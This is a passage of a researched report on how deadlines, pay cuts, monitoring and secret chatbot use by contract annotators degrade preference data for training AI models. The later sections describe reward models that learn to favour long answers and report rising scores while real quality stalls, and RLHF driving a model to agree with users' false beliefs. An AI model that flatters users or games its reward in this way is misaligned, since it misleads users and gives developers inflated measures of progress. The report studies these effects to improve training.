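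Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers* quotes the new rule: "You should not skip prompts that require specialized domain knowledge." Raters had to judge the parts they understood and note that they lacked knowledge of the subject. They could skip a prompt only if it was missing much of the information or contained harmful material that required a special consent form. One contractor objected that the point of skipping had been to pass the prompt to someone better able to judge it.

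Google responded that raters also assess style and format, and that their ratings don't directly affect its algorithms but, combined, help it measure how well its systems work. This is partly fair, because someone without medical training can tell whether an answer is well organized, and the added note lets Google discount the rest of the rating. But the rule does harm if Google ignores the note, or if the rater has to give one overall score that mixes presentation with accuracy, since a fluent answer with a wrong dose could then score highly. The ratings could also mislead Google even if they were never used in training, for example if it used them to choose between two versions of the model.

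General ability helps little with specialized questions, as the skilled non-experts who tried GPQA showed even with the web and plenty of time.

A developer would need different checks to detect these problems.

| Problem | Who has the credential | Who judges | Check that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody verified the degree | Possibly no one | The contractor | Ask the university or licensing board |
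| Experts sit idle | The recruited expert | A lower-paid worker | Match recruits to the delivered work |
| Traded account | The account owner | Someone the owner hired | Confirm identity during the work |
| Question outside the rater's field | The rater, in another subject | The same rater | Match each question to the rater's field |

### How often crowd workers use AI

Even a qualified person working under their own name can have a chatbot write the answer. Researchers have measured this practice on crowdsourcing platforms.

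Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid Mechanical Turk workers $1 to summarize a medical research abstract in about 100 words. They collected 46 summaries from 44 workers around June 1, 2023. To identify those written by a chatbot, they trained a small language model on human and ChatGPT summaries. The human examples included 128 summaries from a 2019 study, before ChatGPT existed. The researchers generated 320 ChatGPT summaries using the same instructions.

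This classifier was right 99% of the time on examples it had not seen. It put the probability of AI authorship above 50% for 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) and above 98% for 15 of them (33%). The sample was small, so the margins of error are wide, extending down to 20% for the 33% estimate and up to 61% for the 46% estimate.

The researchers also recorded keystrokes, which showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything. The classifier correctly labeled all five as human, but this is weak evidence, because a classifier that mislabeled one human-written summary in five would still get all five right about a third of the time. The pasted summaries provide stronger evidence. The classifier labeled 10 of the 13 that shared little wording with the original abstract as AI-written, which suggests that workers had pasted in something other than the abstract.

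The follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023), repeated the task a month later with 168 people on Prolific and estimated that about a third used AI. The researchers then randomly assigned another 720 people to different combinations of requests and obstacles meant to discourage AI use. With no request or obstacle, an estimated 28% used AI. The share fell to 16% when the researchers directly asked people not to use it and also made the text harder to copy. Asking people to use their own words made no significant difference.

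Of 31 people whose submissions showed nearly certain signs of AI use, only 11 acknowledged it afterward. If other AI users are equally reluctant, a vendor that simply asks its annotators whether they used AI will identify about a third of those who did.

In a newer study, *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) asked 250 people on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in July and August 2025 how they felt about drones collecting their data. They classed a survey respondent as a suspected AI user if the person admitted using AI or repeatedly pasted in outside text.

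| Study | Date | Platform and task | Estimated AI use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | June 2023 | Mechanical Turk, summaries | 33–46% |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, follow-up | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries | 33–35% |
| The same, second experiment | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries, no request or obstacle | 28% |
| The same, second experiment | July 2023 | Prolific, summaries, direct request and obstacle | 16% |
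| Xu and Malkin | Summer 2025 | Prolific, survey | 8% |
| Xu and Malkin | Summer 2025 | Mechanical Turk, survey | 84% |

The lower figure for Prolific in 2025 could reflect a different task rather than a drop in AI use. Summarizing a medical abstract is tedious and a chatbot does it well, while people can quickly say how they feel about drones. The studies also used different detection methods. The 8% is only four people out of 50, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 19%. On Mechanical Turk, 41% of participants had closely related internet addresses, which may indicate coordinated accounts, so the rate of AI use found there is probably a poor guide to ordinary workers elsewhere.

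None of these studies covers professionals grading model answers. Much of what vendors buy from experts, such as written explanations and rubrics, resembles the summaries more than the opinion survey. Experts have more to lose if a vendor removes them, but the time they save by using AI is also worth more. Education alone doesn't prevent AI use, as a survey of 155 researchers about AI use by crowd workers shows. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* that nine respondents admitted to using AI to fill in parts of that very survey, though nobody had told them not to. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowd workers, 44 had noticed some that came from AI. That figure counts researchers, so it doesn't indicate how much of the work was affected.

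### Dismissals from OpenAI projects

The most direct evidence about a frontier developer comes from *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026), an article on the news site 404 Media. Cox obtained internal documents and interviewed three contractors who rate and critique ChatGPT's answers or do related work for OpenAI. Some of the projects have more than ten thousand contractors.

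Two of the three said that people had lost their jobs for using AI. One said this happened "all the time" and that using AI was the surest way to get removed quickly. Another admitted having used AI and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. This contractor said they had needed "a little boost" and felt no joy in the work. Shrinking time allowances may give others a more pressing reason to use AI.

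Two of the contractors worked for Mercor. The company told Cox that its contracts prohibit annotators from using language models to complete projects, and that it immediately removes anyone it confirms has done so.

These accounts establish that AI-written work reached the review stage on OpenAI projects, but not how much of it there was. The contractor who described the dismissals as constant said there were "tons" of cases in a group of thousands, which could mean 1% of them or 20%. Dismissals also include only the people reviewers catch, so an increase could mean more AI use or better detection.

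Cox also spoke to a fourth contractor, who had trained models for various companies. This person sometimes chose answers at random and sometimes picked the worst one as sabotage. The coin-flip model accounts for random choices by careless annotators, but not for sabotage. Suppose careful annotators prefer the better of two answers 73% of the time. If one in ten annotators guesses instead, the overall share falls to about 71%. If one in ten reverses their judgment, it falls to about 68%, which is twice as large a drop. Checks for AI use would not catch this person, though golden questions might.

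### Errors in detecting AI use

The internal rules for the OpenAI projects bar reviewers from using AI detectors, describing them as unreliable. The detector GPTZero recognized only six of ten summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues had produced with ChatGPT. They got much better results from a classifier built for one specific task, but that approach would be hard for a vendor whose experts write about hundreds of subjects.

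Reviewers instead look at writing style, speed, and the overall pattern of a person's work. People are fairly good at this, but they miss some AI-written work and wrongly suspect some human work. In Xu and Malkin's study, two researchers read and judged every response. They accepted 11 participants whose pasting behavior or own admission pointed to AI use, and suspected 6 others who showed neither sign. Nobody knows for certain which of these people used AI, so the true error rate of either method can't be calculated from the study.

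Speed is a particularly doubtful sign of AI use. In the survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, 44 researchers had noticed AI-written answers, and 28 of them took unusually fast work as a sign. But suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's study spent a median of about ten minutes on its survey, compared with six for everyone else. The difference was not statistically significant, but it does not suggest that AI users finish faster.

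Even a small rate of false suspicion affects many honest people. Suppose annotators write 10% of submissions with AI, and reviewers recognize 70% of these but also suspect 5% of honest work. Among 1,000 submissions, reviewers will correctly suspect 70 and wrongly suspect 45, so almost four in ten suspicions will be wrong.

Judging annotators by several submissions helps a lot if mistakes are random. If reviewers act only when at least three of a person's five submissions look suspicious, they catch 84% of those who always use AI and wrongly accuse about one honest annotator in 860. But mistakes are often not random; for example, an expert who naturally writes in the formal, tidy style of a chatbot will look suspicious every time.

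Under the OpenAI project rules, reviewers don't tell annotators why they suspect AI, so that the clues stay useful. This also makes it hard for innocent annotators to defend themselves. Wrongful removals happen in this industry. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files*, which draws on reporting by Business Insider, says leaked Scale documents labeled some workers as suspected of "cheating" and others as "mistakenly banned".

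### AI use in preference comparisons

All of these detection methods work on prose, but the choice in a preference comparison has no writing style. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (He, Leng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether an AI's ratings could pass for those of another human in a group. The AI was statistically indistinguishable from a human rater on a set of film ratings, but the test could not establish this for a set of judgments about the truth of political claims. Preference comparisons involve both taste and fact, so AI choices may be easier to recognize on some items than on others.

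An AI-written explanation can also accompany a careless choice. Xu and Malkin included a multiple-choice question to check whether people had understood a paragraph. Only 67% of suspected AI users got it right, compared with 91% of the others, even though current chatbots answered it correctly. The researchers think some people used AI for the written answers and clicked through the rest without much attention. An annotator who did this would submit a fluent explanation for the reviewer to read, but the choice used to train the reward model would be close to random.

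Inter-annotator agreement is unlikely to reveal that annotators are secretly using AI. In GDPval, professionals agreed with each other about 71% of the time and with an automated grader about 66% of the time. Suppose 30% of annotators secretly submit the verdicts of one such grader, which always gives the same verdict on the same item. In 9% of pairs, both annotators use the grader and always agree. In 42%, only one uses it, and they agree 66% of the time. In the remaining 49%, neither uses it, and they agree 71% of the time. Overall agreement would be about 71.5%, so the vendor would see almost no change even though the grader made 30% of the judgments.

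### When AI help might improve the work

Using AI doesn't always lower quality. In the follow-up by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries the classifier labeled AI-written kept 40% of the essential keywords from the original abstract, compared with 31% for those it labeled human. People directly asked not to use AI also wrote worse summaries, even when they apparently complied. The researchers warn against equating AI use with cheating. They also found that the AI-written summaries were much more alike, a drawback for a buyer who wants a range of human views.

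Models have improved greatly since 2023, and the best now outscore human experts on GPQA Diamond. On questions with definite answers, an annotator who submits a chatbot's response may well be right more often than an expert who answers without one.

But a developer can get a chatbot's response directly for far less than a vendor charges. It pays experts mainly to find its models' mistakes, and a chatbot similar to the model in training is likely to make many of the same mistakes. Suppose 50 of 1,000 model answers contain an error. An expert finds 30 of the errors but wrongly flags 5% of the correct answers. A chatbot finds only 5 of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct answers. The chatbot is right about 95% of the time and the expert about 93%, but the expert finds six times as many errors.

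Letting experts review an AI's suggestions may not combine the strengths of both. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) describes an experiment in which 410 crowd workers labeled text, some with suggestions from a language model. The suggestions made workers more confident and moved their labels toward the model's, but did not make them faster. AI models also scored higher when evaluated against these labels than against labels from unassisted workers. For some labels, the difference in F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, was as much as 0.56. The tasks were subjective, so suggestions may do less harm where an expert can look up the right answer.

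The rules for reviewers on OpenAI projects are stricter than this evidence requires, since they forbid even Grammarly and translation tools. A physician who thinks in Spanish might explain a diagnosis better with translation software, and AI could help a lawyer find the cases a model cites. A vendor could permit such help and ask experts to record their own choice before they see an AI's opinion of the two answers. If an expert then changed their mind, the developer would have both judgments and could check which was right.

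## Workers' accounts and surveys of deadlines, monitoring and review

Vendors publish little about how long they allow for a task, how they monitor annotators or how they decide whom to keep. Most public information comes from interviews with annotators, their first-person articles and a union survey. These accounts can establish that a practice exists and how annotators reacted to it, but they are weaker evidence about the quality of the work, because nobody re-graded it or compared it with work done under better conditions.

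*You Could Be Next* (Dzieza, 2026), written for The Verge and New York Magazine, is the most detailed reporting and draws on interviews with more than 30 people. Many had worked for Mercor, and most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

### Projects that start and stop without notice

Katya, who had worked in content marketing, spent her first Mercor project writing prompts, ideal answers and rubrics. The pay was good and she enjoyed the work, but Mercor paused the project after two days and canceled it a few days later. Her next offer came at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory video call 45 minutes later, and she worked until she couldn't stay awake. On that project, managers announced new tasks on Slack half an hour ahead. Annotators dropped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could while a bar on the screen showed how many tasks were left.

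The screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes a similar life in *I Work in Hollywood* (2026), counting 20 contracts on five platforms in eight months. An excerpt in Longreads (2026) mentions seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. If those seven had run one after another, they would have averaged less than two weeks each. Annotators on Surge's platform, Data Annotation Tech, told Dzieza that they often learn they have lost the work only when they log in and find no tasks.

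Mercor told Fowler that it tries to give workers "as much notice as possible when these projects change". A spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that project work can pause or end at any time as a client's needs change, and that many complaints came from people who had expected something like a full-time job. In these replies, neither the company nor Hagberg disputed that projects stop suddenly. Industry employees told Dzieza that a developer often pauses a project to see how the first batch of data affects its model, and may then want different data or none. A senior employee of one large vendor said that developers don't keep vendors informed either.

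A shared pool of tasks alone gives an hourly annotator little reason to hurry. Suppose 100 people share 300 tasks that usually take half an hour each. The pool lasts about 90 minutes, and someone who spends 20 minutes on each task still earns 90 minutes' pay. At a piece rate of $20 a task, the same person would earn about $90, compared with $60 at the usual pace. Hourly annotators who rush are probably worried about losing the project, and several told Dzieza that managers threatened to remove people who were too slow.

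Sudden starts probably lower quality because people work when they are tired and grade answers before they know the instructions well. Dzieza's interviews show the tiredness and the rush. They don't show that the judgments were worse, though that is a reasonable inference.

### Shorter time allowances and lower pay

Nearly everyone Dzieza interviewed said that demands rose, time allowances shrank and pay fell as a project went on. Katya's third project closely resembled her first but paid $8 an hour less. She had the same amount of time but also had to find prompts that made the model fail. A retail expert had to write requests for inventory dashboards that models would fail to complete correctly. The target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, then to three and a half.

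According to Dzieza's industry sources, these cuts often result from the way vendors price their work. For example, a vendor might charge a developer $150 a task, expecting to pay an annotator $100 for an hour's work. If the developer then changes the instructions and the task takes 90 minutes, the whole $150 goes to the annotator at the old wage. The vendor can restore its $50 margin by cutting pay to about $67 an hour or by holding annotators to 60 minutes.

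The two options save the vendor the same amount but are likely to affect the work differently. Lower pay still gives annotators time for the new steps, but those with better offers may quit, and the bonus experiments suggest that those who stay will take less care. A shorter time allowance leaves no time for the new steps, and the time-limit experiments suggest that this will do the most harm on long or technical tasks.

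Annotators may get faster with practice, but new recruits lack that experience, and defeating a model gets harder as the model improves. If each doubling of experience cut the time for a task by a fifth, someone who needed eight hours at first would still need three and a half by about the thirteenth task. A linguist who had steady rubric work for a year told Dzieza that in late 2025 he went from submitting three or four rubrics a week to one at most, because the model could now handle almost anything he asked. Everyone else on the project had the same trouble.

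The retail expert responded to the shorter time targets by asking chatbots how to write a prompt that would defeat the model, then asking another chatbot to make the result sound human. This is the clearest case in Dzieza's article of a shorter time target changing what a worker submits. It is one person's account, but the person had no obvious reason to invent it, since Mercor forbids such help.

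The largest documented pay cut affected people working for Meta. In November 2025 Mercor ended a project called Musen, which paid $21 an hour, and invited its workers to join a project called Nova at $16. Musen had about 5,000 people in its Slack workspace. Business Insider reports that the Musen work included ranking models' answers to prompts, and that two people who received the Nova offer thought the new work looked similar. Lindsay, a graphic designer who joined Nova, told Dzieza it was exactly the same job. A Musen worker told Business Insider that managers had repeatedly stressed how happy the client was, and that the project had been extended to the end of the year.

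Nova also had no team leads at first, and Mercor had removed the support channels and direct messages. People didn't know whether to repeat their qualifying tests or how to begin. Annotators who have nobody to ask about an ambiguous instruction will interpret it differently, and their choices will disagree for reasons unrelated to the answers. The $16 pay was below the minimum wage in some states, as a supervisor acknowledged in Slack, so people with other options had good reason to leave.

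None of the reporting shows what happened to the quality of the data produced for Meta. Mercor or Meta could probably find out by comparing each person's results on golden questions before and after the pay cut, since many of the same people continued the work. They would have to separate the effect of lower pay from the effect of losing the team leads.

### Monitoring software and unpaid hours

Mercor annotators install a program called Insightful, which tracks their working time to the second and records what they do on the computer. Chris, who used to draft episodes of an unscripted television show, told Dzieza that Mercor could deduct time the software classified as unproductive. If he typed nothing for a few minutes, the program prompted him to say whether he had been working. Vendors told Dzieza they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop people from using AI.

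Much of an annotator's work involves no typing. Reading two model answers of 750 words each takes about six minutes at an ordinary pace, and checking a source takes longer. A prompt that appears after a few minutes of inactivity could lead annotators to start writing before they have finished reading. The accounts suggest this effect but do not prove it, and an annotator could presumably dismiss the prompt and keep reading.

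Unpaid work is better documented. Chris saw people write in Slack that a difficult task had taken them past the target time, and the next day they were gone. Worried that he would be next, he began switching the software off while he read the instructions. When he reached the target time, he stopped the clock and kept working for free.

These unpaid hours may well improve the feedback, since Chris used them to finish the task properly, but they also make the vendor's time records inaccurate. Suppose a task takes most people six and a half hours and the target is five. If everyone stops recording time at five hours, the task will appear to take five hours, and the vendor may lower the target to four. A worker paid $50 an hour would earn $250 for the task, or about $38 for each hour worked.

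The ratchet effect is economists' term for tightening a target once people meet it. Workers usually respond by holding back so that their employer doesn't learn how fast they can work. An annotator who could lose the project tomorrow has little reason to do this, because they may be gone before the target gets tighter.

False time records could also lead a developer that filters out suspiciously fast work to discard the judgments of people like Chris, who took longer than the log shows. Monitoring fails at one of its stated purposes if people can turn it off, as the retail expert did before consulting the chatbots.

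### Target times in a survey of 160 data workers

The Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), which represents some of the people who rate answers for Google, and the advocacy group TechEquity surveyed American data workers between April and July 2025. Their report, *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, combines 160 survey responses with interviews of 15 of the respondents. They tested the questions on union members, then shared the survey on social media and through workers' networks.

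The respondents worked for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and Welocalize. Their median wage was $15 an hour, so most were not the highly paid specialists Mercor recruits, though some had doctorates. One worker with a PhD said an employer had wanted experts in specific areas of biology but, apart from one task, gave them the same work as people without advanced degrees.

Of the respondents, 69% had to meet target times, which the industry calls average estimated times. More than half of that group, or at least a third of everyone surveyed, said the targets were often too short to do the task accurately. More than 60% said they at least occasionally skipped tasks or passed them up to someone else because there wasn't enough time, and 33% did so often every week.

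The survey's findings on skipped tasks come closest to measuring an effect on the data, although they are self-reported. Feedback may improve if a skipped task goes to someone with more time. But if the task passes through several people with the same target, the one who finally accepts it may be the one who least understands how long it should take. The survey doesn't show which usually happens.

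In the interviews, a Telus worker described a five-minute target for reviewing YouTube videos that could run for three hours. Someone who took ten minutes would get paid for five. A worker who watches at normal speed for five minutes sees less than 3% of a three-hour video, and would have to judge that it breaks no rules without having seen the rest. The worker said the limit made it hard to be accurate.

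A former Outlier worker said in an interview that some tasks expired after an hour, and anyone who hadn't finished lost all pay for the task. On one project, the worker said, annotators had two hours to make a model misbehave and earned nothing if it didn't. This rule gives annotators a strong reason to submit a doubtful failure in the last few minutes. It also penalizes them when the model behaves well, as the developer presumably wants it to. The interview doesn't establish how often people exaggerated a failure.

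### Unclear standards and unpaid training

The survey also asked how well respondents understood what their employers expected.

| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| Are the standards for staying in good standing clear? | Completely 14%, somewhat unclear 50%, very unclear 36% |
| How effective was your training? | Highly 15%, moderately 49%, not effective 36% |
| How often do you get tasks you weren't trained for? | Several times a day 20%, several times a week 26%, at least monthly 37%, never 13% |
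| Do you get paid for training? | No, 26% |
| Do you get paid for qualifying tests? | No, 53% |

AWU-CWA and TechEquity summarize the third answer by saying that 87% regularly get tasks they are not adequately trained for, but that figure includes people who said it happened about once a month. The share who said it happened several times a week or more, 46%, is a better measure of how many do such work routinely.

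Unclear standards don't necessarily make people careless, and the proofreading experiments suggest that a vendor may benefit from hiding its pass mark. But annotators need to know what makes one answer better than another, and many respondents seem to have lacked this information as well as the pass mark. One who had worked on several platforms said it was impossible to improve because reviewers rejected work without giving a reason.

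Strict accuracy targets give raters a reason to learn what reviewers like, which is a different skill from judging answers. A GlobalLogic worker in Texas said raters had to reach 97% accuracy with instructions that didn't cover the range of answers they saw. If a careful rater matches the company's answer 90% of the time and the company checks 50 items, the rater has only about a 3% chance of reaching 97%. Learning reviewers' preferences would improve those odds.

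Reviewers may also know less than the people they review. A former Outlier worker with expertise in business said that a reviewer without that expertise had marked down their work. There was an appeal process, but managers advised people to raise their average by submitting more good work instead. If workers follow that advice, the mistaken correction stays in the data and the expert has a reason to work faster. This is one worker's account, and it does not show how common such corrections are.

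Unpaid training gives people a reason to skim the instructions. Independent contractors were the most likely to go unpaid for training, at 56%, compared with 10% of full-time employees. An annotator who earns $30 an hour and spends two unpaid hours reading the guidelines would effectively earn about $28.60 an hour if the project then provided 40 hours of work, but $22.50 if it provided only six. Short projects therefore reduce the reward for learning the instructions, and the instructions may change anyway. A fact-checker in Florida described three or four revisions in a row and guessed that poor instructions caused 75% of unusable work.

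Workers also spend unpaid time waiting for tasks. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers, and only 30% said their employer paid them for it. A 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, quoted by AlgorithmWatch, found that 7.8 of their 22.7 weekly hours on the platform were unpaid. An annotator who has waited all afternoon will probably accept a task in an unfamiliar field rather than keep waiting, but neither source tests this.

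### Google's raters in 2023 and 2025

Before expert annotation became a large business, raters for Google made similar complaints about lack of time. In *Google's Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, Alba (2023) reported for Bloomberg that raters worked through the outsourcing companies Appen and Accenture for as little as $14 an hour. Internal documents showed deadlines as short as three minutes for checking an answer. Ed Stackhouse, who worked for Appen, wrote to Congress in May 2023 that the speed of review could make Bard "faulty" and "dangerous".

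Some of the raters' haste was deliberate. Google told them in its guidelines to look for misleading content using what they already knew or a quick web search, and said they didn't need a rigorous fact check to judge helpfulness. In one example, an answer to a question about who Michael Jackson was gave the wrong year for one of his films, and Google treated this as a minor error. That seems sensible for a film, but the same guidelines also discussed evidence for the right dose of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and a quick search is a much worse basis for judging a dose.

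Stackhouse also said some type of AI flagged raters who took too long. Google disputed that description and said Appen was responsible for performance reviews. The rest of its reply resembled the one it gave in 2024 about raters judging unfamiliar subjects. Google's denial concerned automatic flagging and didn't address whether three minutes was enough or whether raters feared the consequences of taking longer.

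By 2025, people working on Google projects through GlobalLogic and its subcontractors described five-minute targets. One told AWU-CWA and TechEquity that they fact-checked all day under a strict handling time, which managers monitored closely. Another recalled a meeting where the man in charge of rating projects for Google told workers to get their times down or lose their jobs. These accounts support Stackhouse's complaint about pressure, but they describe threats and monitoring by people, so they don't establish whether software flagged slow raters in 2023.

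These accounts also can't show whether the pressure increased, because the vendors were different and a five-minute fact check may be harder or easier than a three-minute audit of an answer's helpfulness. More senior workers were also dissatisfied with their pay. The Nation (2025) reports that 70% of the GlobalLogic workers promoted alongside one rater received no raise, and that subcontracted staff earned about two-thirds as much as their coworkers.

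Andrew Lauzon, a GlobalLogic rater and union member, made the most specific claim about quality. In an interview quoted by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, Lauzon said that raters who didn't know something were told to ask Gemini, the model they were helping to improve, and finish in five minutes rather than spend an hour researching it themselves. If Gemini gives a wrong answer and repeats the mistake when a rater asks it to check, the rater will mark the answer correct. The account shows how a time target can lead directly to a false judgment, but Lauzon didn't say how many judgments were affected.

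### Who speaks and who stays silent

People with a grievance are more likely to talk to a reporter or fill in a union's questionnaire. The survey invitation, TechEquity and AWU-CWA's *AI Raters/Data Workers Survey*, said the results would support organizations "working to build worker power". The Alphabet Workers Union's press release, *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025), calls on data workers to join the union's campaign. The answers may still be accurate, but satisfied raters had less reason to spend ten minutes on the survey.

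The distortion could be large. Suppose workers who found their target times too short were three times as likely to respond as those who didn't. If half of the respondents with targets said their targets were too short, the true share among all workers with targets would be a quarter. A larger survey recruited in the same way would have the same problem. Even a quarter would affect a lot of feedback, and those workers might be concentrated on the longest and most difficult tasks.

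Unhappy annotators also face pressure to stay quiet. Their contracts typically forbid them to identify the client or describe their work in detail. Dzieza found that some are so afraid of breaking the rules that in public forums they invent code names for projects that already have code names. Those who still have work have the most to lose by speaking, so interviews may underrepresent annotators who are afraid to talk as well as those who are satisfied.

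Some raters who complained lost their jobs. Appen dismissed Stackhouse and five colleagues in June 2023, citing business conditions, and reinstated them later that month after they filed a complaint with the federal labor board. AFP reports that GlobalLogic dismissed almost 250 people in September 2025 after several had complained about pay. The company had already laid off hundreds that year, so the timing alone doesn't prove retaliation, but it could easily discourage others from talking.

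Secrecy can also lower quality by hiding who does good work. Matthew McMullen, an executive who has worked in the industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that annotators can't demand what they are worth if they can't prove what they have done. For the same reason, a vendor can't easily tell a chemist who spent six careful months on another vendor's project from applicants who did the same work badly.

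Many of the accounts are partly favorable. Katya said her first project was "like having a real job". Dzieza also met a playwright who earned $10,000 a month and a chemist who had found work demonstrating poker and singing. People who joined Mercor early said it paid better than elsewhere and had human supervisors who answered questions. Futurism, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, mentions a video editor who had captioned and rated clips for Mercor for six months, much longer than Fowler's typical project.

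The union's respondents liked working from home and choosing their hours, which let people with illnesses or young children earn an income. A Telus worker in Virginia said the job could be perfect if the company fixed some of its problems. Several workers took pride in the work and were frustrated mainly because they couldn't do it well. One GlobalLogic worker had spent a year learning to judge a model's accuracy, tone and grammar. She enjoyed it until her managers began giving her a different kind of task each day.

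## How flawed judgments affect the trained model

A rater with five minutes to check an answer may misjudge it, but one error among many thousands of judgments has little effect on a model. The harm depends on how many judgments are wrong and whether the errors cancel out. Researchers have studied this by deliberately corrupting training data and measuring the resulting models.

### Guesses and shared habits

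In Liu and colleagues' coin-flip model, guessing narrows the reward gap between two answers but doesn't reverse their order. If 80% of careful annotators prefer the better answer and annotators guess on 30% of comparisons, that answer wins 71% of the time. The reward gap falls from ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39 to ln(0.71/0.29) ≈ 0.90.

Collecting more data can make up for annotators' guessing. When two answers are close in quality, and annotators judge a share θ of comparisons carefully and guess on the rest, a developer needs about 1/θ² times as many judgments to measure the preference as well as if every comparison were judged carefully. At θ = 0.7, that is roughly twice as many.

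Errors that all lean the same way are more harmful. Suppose that on the other 30% of comparisons, annotators choose the longer answer nine times out of ten instead of guessing, and the shorter answer is better.

| Careful annotators who prefer the better answer | Its share if 30% of judgments are guesses | Its share if 30% of judgments favor length |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 71% | 59% |
| 60% | 57% | 45% |

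In the second row, the habit of favoring length puts the worse answer ahead, and collecting more judgments makes that result more likely. The worse answer wins a majority of 100 judgments about 82% of the time, and a majority of 1,000 about 99.9% of the time. The reward model learns what the chosen answers have in common, so if length predicts the choice, it also gives higher scores to long answers that nobody has judged.

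Annotators who work under the same conditions may well make the same errors. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize, but have not yet tested, that sustained strain could shift many annotators' preferences in the same direction. Averaging their judgments would not remove such a shift. Correlated errors also make a dataset less informative than its size suggests. If the errors of any two annotators have a correlation of 0.1, 100 judgments of an item provide about as much information as nine independent ones.

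A short target time for everyone on a project could have this effect if hurried people take similar shortcuts. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public compares chatbots, warns that some users may vote on length, tone or formatting without reading both answers carefully. Experts who are short of time might do the same, but the warning concerns volunteers and offers no measurement of professionals.

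### Models trained on corrupted labels

In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) trained a small language model to summarize posts and answer requests. They used a much larger reward model, treated as a perfect judge, to choose between pairs of answers, then introduced errors into its choices. In one version the errors were purely random. In another they were more common when the two answers were close in quality, and in a third they came from adding random noise to the judge's scores. They measured the win rate, which is how often the perfect judge preferred the trained model's answer to the starting model's.

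When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, adding ten percentage points of errors lowered the trained model's win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The trained model still won more than half the time when 45% of the labels were wrong, but at 50% it did worse than the starting model. All three kinds of error did about the same harm. However, none of them favored a trait such as length, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of habits that annotators share.

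Annotators can guess more often than these percentages without doing the same damage to the model, because a guess is right half the time. If annotators were always right when they didn't guess, guessing on 40% of the comparisons would make about 20% of the labels wrong.

Later work also appears to show that reward models can tolerate many arbitrary labels. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports accuracy on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Accuracy was 84.3% with the original training labels, 80.4% when arbitrary labels replaced a quarter of them, and 75.7% when they replaced half. It fell to 53.2%, close to chance, only when every label was arbitrary.

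But accuracy measures only whether the preferred answer scores higher, so a reward model can deteriorate with little change in its accuracy. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) trained two reward models on versions of a public dataset with between 0% and 50% of the labels swapped at random. Swapping 10% lowered the smaller model's accuracy by 0.9 points, which a developer would probably overlook. Swapping about 16% halved the average gap between its scores for the two answers. Halving the larger model's gap took about 33%. The coin-flip arithmetic gives 25% for close comparisons, which is between the two models' results.

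Even random labeling errors can leave a systematic bias in a reward model. As the share of swapped labels rose from 0% to 50%, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 to 0.39. With little else to learn from, the model relies on surface features. A developer can't correct this by rescaling the scores, which would work only if every gap between them had shrunk in proportion.

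The harm also depended on which labels were wrong. Wu swapped 30% of the labels, first on the pairs with the clearest difference in quality and then on the closest pairs. Errors on clear pairs did little damage to the reward model, while errors on close pairs nearly destroyed what it had learned. Mistakes in expert annotation can therefore be especially harmful, because experts often have to choose between responses of similar quality.

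In the last step, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. The benefit of picking shrank as the share of wrong labels grew, and at 50% the picked answers were no better than randomly chosen ones. Even that reward model scored its picks higher as the number of answers grew, so a developer that judged progress by those scores would have seen steady improvement.

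Wu also tested whether people notice when a choice is recorded wrongly. Fifty people on Prolific compared pairs of answers and explained their choices. On a fifth of the trials, the explanation page showed the answer they had rejected as the one they had selected. They missed 91% of these swaps, and many justified the answer they had rejected. Vendors often ask for a written explanation as evidence of care, but an annotator can evidently write a convincing one for a choice they never made. These were ordinary participants, and a physician who had spent twenty minutes on a case would be harder to fool.

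### How training enlarges a small bias

RLHF makes high-scoring answers more common, so it can turn a slight preference among annotators into a strong habit in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work this out for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. In the idealized version of RLHF they analyze, the trained model gives an answer with a probability proportional to

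(its probability before training) × e^(βr)

where r is the answer's reward and β measures how strongly training pushes toward high rewards.

Suppose the starting model goes along with a user's false belief 30% of the time, and annotators prefer the agreeable answer to the correction in 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that preference gives agreeable answers a reward advantage of about 0.5. If the answers are otherwise equal, the model's behavior changes as follows.

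| Strength of training, β | Share of answers that agree with the false belief |
|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 4 | 76% |
| 10 | 98% |

Nearly four in ten judgments favored the correction, but after strong training the model almost never gives it. The effect is small if the starting model is already so confident in the facts that it rarely agrees. In their experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that rewards were often higher for agreement, and that training shifted the model toward agreement in every configuration they tried.

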